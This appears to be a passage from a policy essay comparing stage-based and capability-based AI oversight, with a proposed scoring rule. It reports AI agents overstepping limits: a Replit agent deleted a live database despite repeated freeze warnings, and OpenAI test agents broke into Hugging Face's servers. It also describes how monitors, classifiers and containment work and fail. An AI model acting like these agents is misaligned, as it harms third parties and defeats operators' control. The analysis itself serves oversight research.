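SaaStr describes the agent's direct access to the live database during development as the "biggest issue". Lemkin's team had not realised that the development version and the live app shared a database. Deleting records takes no special skill, so a threshold set at expert hacking would have been irrelevant. A more capable agent might even have been safer, if it had followed the freeze more reliably.

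Replit's main remedy was to change which database the agent could reach. The agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, while the published app uses the live one. If the same agent made the same mistake now, it would wipe test records and leave the roughly 2,400 live ones intact.

The agent also ignored its instructions, so permission was only partly to blame. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and doubts that the new arrangement can truly enforce a freeze. But the agent's disobedience led to a deleted database because it had permission to make the deletion. An instruction protects data only if the model follows it, whereas an agent with no connection to the live database cannot delete it by mistake. Withholding access is weaker protection against an agent that can obtain access for itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Access therefore needs its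 own controls at every level of capability, and more capable agents need stronger ones.

### Tests that need safeguards switched off

Strict rules for capable models could also make it harder to find out what those models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the best case for this objection, even though its own tests went wrong. AISI wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve with a model, but a hacking test run with the filters on partly measures the filters. If a rule kept every safeguard running, testers could therefore miss the ability that ought to trigger the rule.

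Outside testers also need unusual access to help improve safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found weaknesses, including ways round the filters that worked for many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. David Rein of METR similarly found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

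These are good reasons to let testers remove filters, but not the other safeguards. A filter blocks the attempt that the tester wants to measure. A restricted network, or a monitor that intervenes only when an agent targets an outside party, need not affect the agent's attempt at the permitted target.

AISI has drawn much the same distinction since its incident. It is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It already used such network controls in all its other evaluations, so they are evidently workable. They may make the exercises less realistic, since an agent that cannot download a tool might look weaker than it would in an attacker's hands. It is still unclear how much weaker.

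The burden also depends on what officials have to approve. Spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search would take about 23,500 hours, or roughly 13 years of one person's work. Approving a test environment and inspecting it regularly would take far less time, and would more directly address the fault that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet.

### Would heavy duties slow defensive work?

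According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued in July that open models give cybersecurity defenders more to work with, and rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models. The underlying point is sound, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who has to repair it. A rule triggered by that ability therefore burdens both.

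There is some evidence that the benefit is real, such as the two unknown flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's tests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A rule that kept those models idle until Anthropic had finished every safeguard might have delayed the discovery.

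Both discoveries came from models that their developers still controlled, so they are a better argument for permitting contained research than for releasing weights, as Huang wants. Huang also has a commercial interest in open models, because Nvidia sells the chips they run on.

Containment and monitoring slow research but don't forbid it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power, which is expensive but hardly prohibitive for a frontier AI company. That estimate leaves out staff time and delayed experiments.

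Reporting also burdens developers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex benchmarks for agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure. They argue, however, that developers already publish such scores when they release models, so reporting them for major internal updates would add little work. This is convincing for a handful of standard tests, but less so for a full safety argument about every internal version, particularly when a company changes its models every few weeks.

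The greater harm may be to defenders outside the large companies. A small security firm can't use an unreleased model unless the developer admits it to a trusted-access programme. Duties that delay release would keep such firms waiting while the developer's own staff use the stronger model.

### Incentives not to look

If a company would face heavy duties once it learned that its model can break into networks, it has a reason to avoid finding out. It could test gently or give the agent poor tools. It could also move the work to a country with lighter rules or keep awkward results from outsiders. This concern is based more on these strong incentives than on documented cases.

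The 2026 incidents show how much information regulators could lose, because one company's disclosure led to the next. If OpenAI had expected honesty to result in a ban on further testing, it might have said less, and some of the other break-ins might still be unknown.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a developer revealed it was moving much more of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up in response. They suggest giving the public a summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that regulators could still find a company's practices concerning, but oversight would be of little use if regulators could never reach that conclusion.

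Making testing compulsory at fixed points would help, because a company could not then avoid a duty by not learning what its model can do. A compute threshold could set one of those points, though compute is a flawed measure of ability. Lawmakers could also treat prompt, honest reports more leniently than concealment. The EU's sandboxes already offer similar leniency by protecting good-faith participants from fines.

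### Who can afford the rules?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarizes the competition objection: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder.

Fixed costs create this problem. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, that is half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, 1% for a company with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Monitoring costs, by contrast, rise and fall with how much a developer uses its models.

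California's revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of the duties on internal use. A system keyed only to capability can't make that exemption. If a company with 30 employees builds a model that can attack well-defended networks, the model is as dangerous as it would be at a larger company, and a consistent capability rule has to cover it. Legislators then have to choose between exempting a dangerous model and imposing costs that its developer may not survive. Shared test facilities or public funding for tests could lower the developer's costs.

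### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, takes the competition objection further. He called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. Sacks wrote that the plan's costs are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. He had made the same charge against Amodei before, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

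People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that AI needs some regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are spending money on politics to influence AI rules, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

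Sacks is right about fixed costs, but the point about small custom models is weaker. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier models, and most custom models built for businesses are far less capable. The exceptions are custom versions of very capable models, which can keep the original's dangerous abilities. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their guardrails. A badly drawn threshold could catch harmless products, which is a reason to draw it carefully.

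The plan would also slow Anthropic down. It includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, which would most affect a company whose models already do much of its research. Competitors could catch up with Anthropic if the wait applied only to the leading companies, but applying it equally to everyone might preserve the current ranking, which would benefit whoever was ahead.

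Fortune replied to Sacks in August that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive without being open to newcomers. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, though safety rules are only one of many reasons. A better answer is that Anthropic's motives do not settle whether the danger exists. AISI, which has no model to sell, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives matters more when choosing who should write the thresholds, audit the companies and decide on exemptions. Those people should not depend on Anthropic for their information or their next job.

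According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability needs no licensing office and costs a small firm with a harmless product little. But it generally covers products a company has supplied to someone, so it too depends on deployment stage. OpenAI never supplied customers with the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Victims might sue for negligence instead, but they would first have to know they had a claim, and some of the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing.

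## How could oversight take account of both?

Older fields already use both kinds of rules. In US drug trials, a new drug reaches more people only as evidence about it builds up, so permission depends on the stage of testing. In biosafety, an organism's hazard determines the precautions, even if the organism will never leave the laboratory. AI oversight can borrow from both, but neither fits it completely.

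### Permission before the first dose

Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a company must file an investigational new drug application before giving people an unapproved drug. The application contains the results of laboratory and animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial can begin once an ethics board has approved it. The agency can stop the trial at any time by ordering a "clinical hold".

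The number of people exposed then grows in phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, mainly to test safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. If the drug may have caused a serious and unexpected reaction, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

A small trial therefore limits the harm a drug can do, but the company still needs permission to run it. The federal exemption for AI pilots, by contrast, excuses systems from requirements because they are pilots. Utah's prescribing pilot is closer to the drug model, because physicians check the system's prescriptions most when they know least about how well it works.

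The comparison with drug trials suits Utah's system because the system's mistakes reach only its own patients, but it suits agents less well. A drug trial with 20 volunteers can injure about 20 people, whereas OpenAI's agents had no users during their tests and still got into another company's servers. A drug also stays the same compound from phase 1 to phase 3, but a developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

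The biggest difference between drugs and AI is how risky testing is before anyone asks for permission. A company can test a drug on cells or animals without an investigational new drug application, since those tests put the public at little risk. The equivalent for AI is the developer's own testing, but most of the 2026 break-ins happened at that stage, so an oversight system copied directly from drug trials would start too late.

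### Precautions that follow the organism

Biosafety oversight starts earlier. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the standard American manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, describes four levels of containment. Level 1 is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and requires little beyond good laboratory practice. Level 4 is for organisms that often kill and for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. Staff there work in air-supplied suits or handle the organism inside sealed cabinets.

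The level also depends on the work. A laboratory can handle routine patient samples containing HIV at level 2, but it needs level 3 to produce the virus in large volumes or high concentrations. If an organism's hazard is uncertain but it is closely related to one that needs level 4, laboratories following the manual keep it at level 4 until they have enough data to decide otherwise. OpenAI uses similar logic in its monitoring rule, treating a new model as at least as capable as the last one.

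None of this depends on whether the laboratory plans to sell anything. The manual is guidance, but separate federal rules require laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins to register and accept inspections. Officials therefore know where those materials are, but they have no equivalent list of unreleased AI models.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because a virus cannot look for a way out of the building. Engineers can design a filter around the size of a particle and expect it to keep working. But a model that is good at hacking can find flaws in its containment that its developers didn't know about, as OpenAI's agents did. Developers also have to run a model to learn how dangerous it is, whereas microbiologists can usually identify an organism before choosing a containment level.

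Containment also limits AI companies more than it limits virus researchers, who can learn most of what they want from a virus while it stays sealed in a cabinet. A coding agent is useful largely because it can reach the company's code and computers.

Even so, the two fields' approaches fit together fairly well. A model's likely capability can determine how strictly it is contained from the first test onwards, and evidence from each stage can determine how quickly more people are exposed to it.

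### What changed after the summer of 2026

In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

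According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the monitoring produces these alerts by using classifiers to check the model's internal activity as it generates each token. When something looks wrong, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company was judging its own system against an event it already understood. An alert also helps only if people believe it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use too long.

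Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence in its hacking tests, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskier internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the isolation software. It did find set-up errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

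Outside testers who evaluate Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced filters must now follow similar practices. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model, closely supervised, look for weaknesses in the environment, and should confirm that the task is solvable. Instructions must tell the model what it may not do. Saying "You do not have internet access" isn't enough, because a configuration error can make it false.

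AISI has made similar changes. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access in a hacking test, which used to be the default. They also check that each task can be solved in the intended way, and design tests assuming that a capable model may overstep its instructions.

These measures have different triggers:

| Measure | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's basic network limits and monitoring | All research systems |
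| OpenAI's virtual machines with two layers of network isolation | High-risk work or untrusted code |
| OpenAI's live monitoring of training and tests, as introduced in August | Models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, when using tools |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Hacking tests of unreleased models with reduced filters |
| Anthropic's wider monitoring after the fact | Most internal use of frontier agents |
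| AISI's new limits on internet access | Hacking tests, whichever model is involved |

Only OpenAI's live monitoring is tied directly to a capability level. Most of the other measures depend on the kind of work or on which safeguards are missing. That makes sense because anyone can leave a network connection open by mistake, and a rule that applies to every test is easier to follow than one that requires staff to rate the model first. Live monitoring uses much more computing power, so reserving it for capable models is easier to justify.

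OpenAI has since moved closer to blanket coverage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools. OpenAI's alignment tests now also cover models used only internally or only to help train other models. Under either policy, the research prototype would have received close scrutiny even though it had no release date.

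### Reviewing the model and reviewing the company

No law specifies these measures, and a company falling behind its competitors could relax them. Most proposals for more durable measures would have companies report to outsiders or give outsiders access.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose an internal-use report that combines stage and capability, because it would be due when a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. Amodei's plan would also require an assessment earlier, when training begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

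The rule's effect then depends on what counts as "substantially" more capable. Suppose a report is due when a model gains 5 points on some capability index, and a company upgrades its internal model by 2 points at a time. The company never has to report if it compares each version with the one before, but it has to report at the third upgrade if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. A rule should use the second method, and it should also cover new access, because a model can become more dangerous without scoring any higher.

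Oversight could instead review the company at regular intervals, regardless of which models it is running. METR tried this approach with four developers in early 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed more continuous oversight by evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. The essay cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

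Evaluators have already started work at two companies. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that will examine its models and safeguards. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

These arrangements are weaker than the banking comparison suggests. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can impose penalties, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. The AI evaluators work at the companies' invitation, which is why Amodei wants governments to make the practice compulsory. Until they do, an evaluator who finds something serious has to rely on publicity and the company's willingness to act.

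Company-wide reviews still have an advantage over reports on individual models, because an evaluator who asks which models are running, and where, might find a prototype that no product plan mentions. But a review held every few months could miss a dangerous change made the day after it ended. Combining company-wide reviews with reports on new models therefore works better than using either alone.

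### Waiting periods and capability limits

Amodei's November plan also addresses the danger of AI speeding up the development of its successors, which neither reports nor reviews would slow down. The proposed law would bar developers from using any new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

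The rule takes account of both capability and stage. A significant jump in capability triggers it, and it restricts one kind of internal use. During the wait, the company could still test the model or use it for safety research.

How much this slows a company depends on how often it produces a much stronger model. If it did so every 60 days, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model from ever helping with capabilities research, because a stronger one would always arrive before the wait ended. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out about 23% of the time.

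Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own trial of the idea, rather than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

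In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much these measures would delay automation. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay adds only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

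These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. They also rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could improve its models in small steps and perhaps never trigger it. As with reports, the remedy is to measure each version against the last one that completed a wait.

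Some critics think the whole approach is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days for each would total 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

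Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to build such systems safely, and less about how waiting periods work. Lifland thinks 90 days is far too short, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference.

OpenAI has proposed limits based more directly on capability. In November 2026, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal would turn capability thresholds like OpenAI's own into a rule for the industry. It depends on a good measure of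 ability, and Kaplan's objections to the suggested measure are serious.

A waiting period and an industry-wide limit would both have done little about the 2026 break-ins. Amodei's waiting period restricts the use of a model in research on its successors, but OpenAI's agents broke in while taking a test. Pacing gives a company more time to fix its test environments, but doesn't ensure that they get fixed.

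### A rule with four inputs

A single rule could use both stage and capability if it replaced "stage" with the facts that stage stands for. The version below is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. A regulator scores three inputs from 1 to 3:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Routine office work | Skilled professional work | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help |
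| Access | Produces text for a person to read | Takes actions from a fixed list | Runs its own code on a networked computer |
| People exposed | Up to 10,000 | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million |

**score = capability × access × people exposed**

A score of 3 or less means light oversight, in which the user only records the project. A score of 4 or 5 means moderate oversight, in which someone independent of the project tests the system before use and keeps checking it. A score of 6 or more means heavy oversight, in which an outside inspector examines the set-up before work starts and officials can halt the work.

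Active safeguards are the fourth input, and they determine whether the work may begin. The inspector counts the independent layers of protection that are switched on and have been tested. Moderate oversight requires one layer, and heavy oversight requires three, including a monitor that can stop the system. Safeguards don't lower the score. If they did, a developer could claim to have strong safeguards and avoid the inspection that would test that claim.

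Utah's acne pilot scores 2 for capability, assuming the underlying model is no better than a skilled professional. It scores 2 for access, because it chooses from a fixed list of treatments, and 1 for people exposed. With hindsight, OpenAI's research prototype scores 3 for capability. It also scores 3 for access, and 1 for people exposed because it had no customers. In a third, invented case, 50 civil servants use one of the most capable models on sale to summarise committee papers. The model can attack networks in principle, but here it only receives and returns text.

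| | Utah prescribing pilot | OpenAI's research prototype | Office summarising pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Safeguard layers needed | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Safeguard layers active | 2: short list, physician approval | At most 1: isolation | Not counted |
| Stage-only verdict | Light | Light | Light |
| Capability-only verdict | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
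| Combined verdict | Moderate; may start | Heavy; may not start | Light; may start |

A rule based only on stage treats all three as small trials and requires little of any of them. A rule based only on capability, with its threshold at level 3, covers the prototype but puts the same burden on the office tool, and it requires nothing extra of a system that prescribes medicine. The combined rule treats each case differently, and it is the only one of the three rules that requires checks on Utah's patients without burdening the office tool.

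The combined rule would have stopped the July test even if nobody yet knew how capable the prototype was. If OpenAI had assumed only that the prototype matched GPT-5.6 Sol, and had rated that model 2, the total score would have been 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, which still requires heavy oversight and three layers of safeguards. With the isolation and live monitoring that OpenAI has since adopted, the same test could probably go ahead.

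Giving a system more access can quickly change how much oversight it needs. Suppose the office gives its summarising tool the staff's passwords and lets it run code to file the papers. The score rises from 3 to 9, even though the model, the pilot and the 50 users haven't changed. Under either of the simpler rules, oversight would stay the same.

The combined rule also gets some things wrong. A list of acne creams and a list of opioids would both score 2 for access, although a mistake with opioids could kill someone. The steps are abrupt, so Utah's pilot would jump from 4 to 8 with its 10,001st patient, however good its record was by then. The Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's facial recognition trial unlawful, but the trial would score only 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, because the software did one simple thing and an officer checked each match.

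A better scale could fix the first two faults. The third is a reason to keep privacy, equality and liability law in force whatever score a system gets. Amodei takes a similar position on federal legislation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal law should mostly set a floor that states can exceed, and complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees on both points.

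### Who would verify the inputs?

Deployment stage and capability need different kinds of checks. A public testing body such as AISI could measure capability, because a developer might not test its own model rigorously. Until the results are in, the regulator could assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor. If that overestimates the model, the developer loses some time, but underestimating it could put an uncontained agent on the internet.

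The people exposed are easy to count in Utah's pilot, because every patient has a prescription record and the state's agreement can cap the number. For the office tool, a list of users and of the people named in the papers would be enough. Counting is much harder for an agent that can leave its test environment, so in such cases the rule relies mostly on capability and access.

Access is probably the hardest input to keep accurate, because an engineer can change it in minutes. The office's own security staff could check what the summarising tool can reach. For a developer's hacking tests, someone has to try connecting to the internet before each test, as Anthropic now requires, and an outside inspector should sometimes repeat the check without warning. Paperwork is not enough for these tests, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that theirs were connected to the internet.

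Inspectors also need to examine safeguards directly, because a written description might not have revealed the weaknesses that METR found in OpenAI's monitoring. They would then have to return to check the fixes.

All these checks depend on the inspector knowing that the system exists. Utah knows about the prescribing pilot because the state approved it, but no outside body had to approve OpenAI's prototype. Even OpenAI apparently lacked a complete list of where that family of models was running, so an inspector would need automatic records of which models are using the company's computers.
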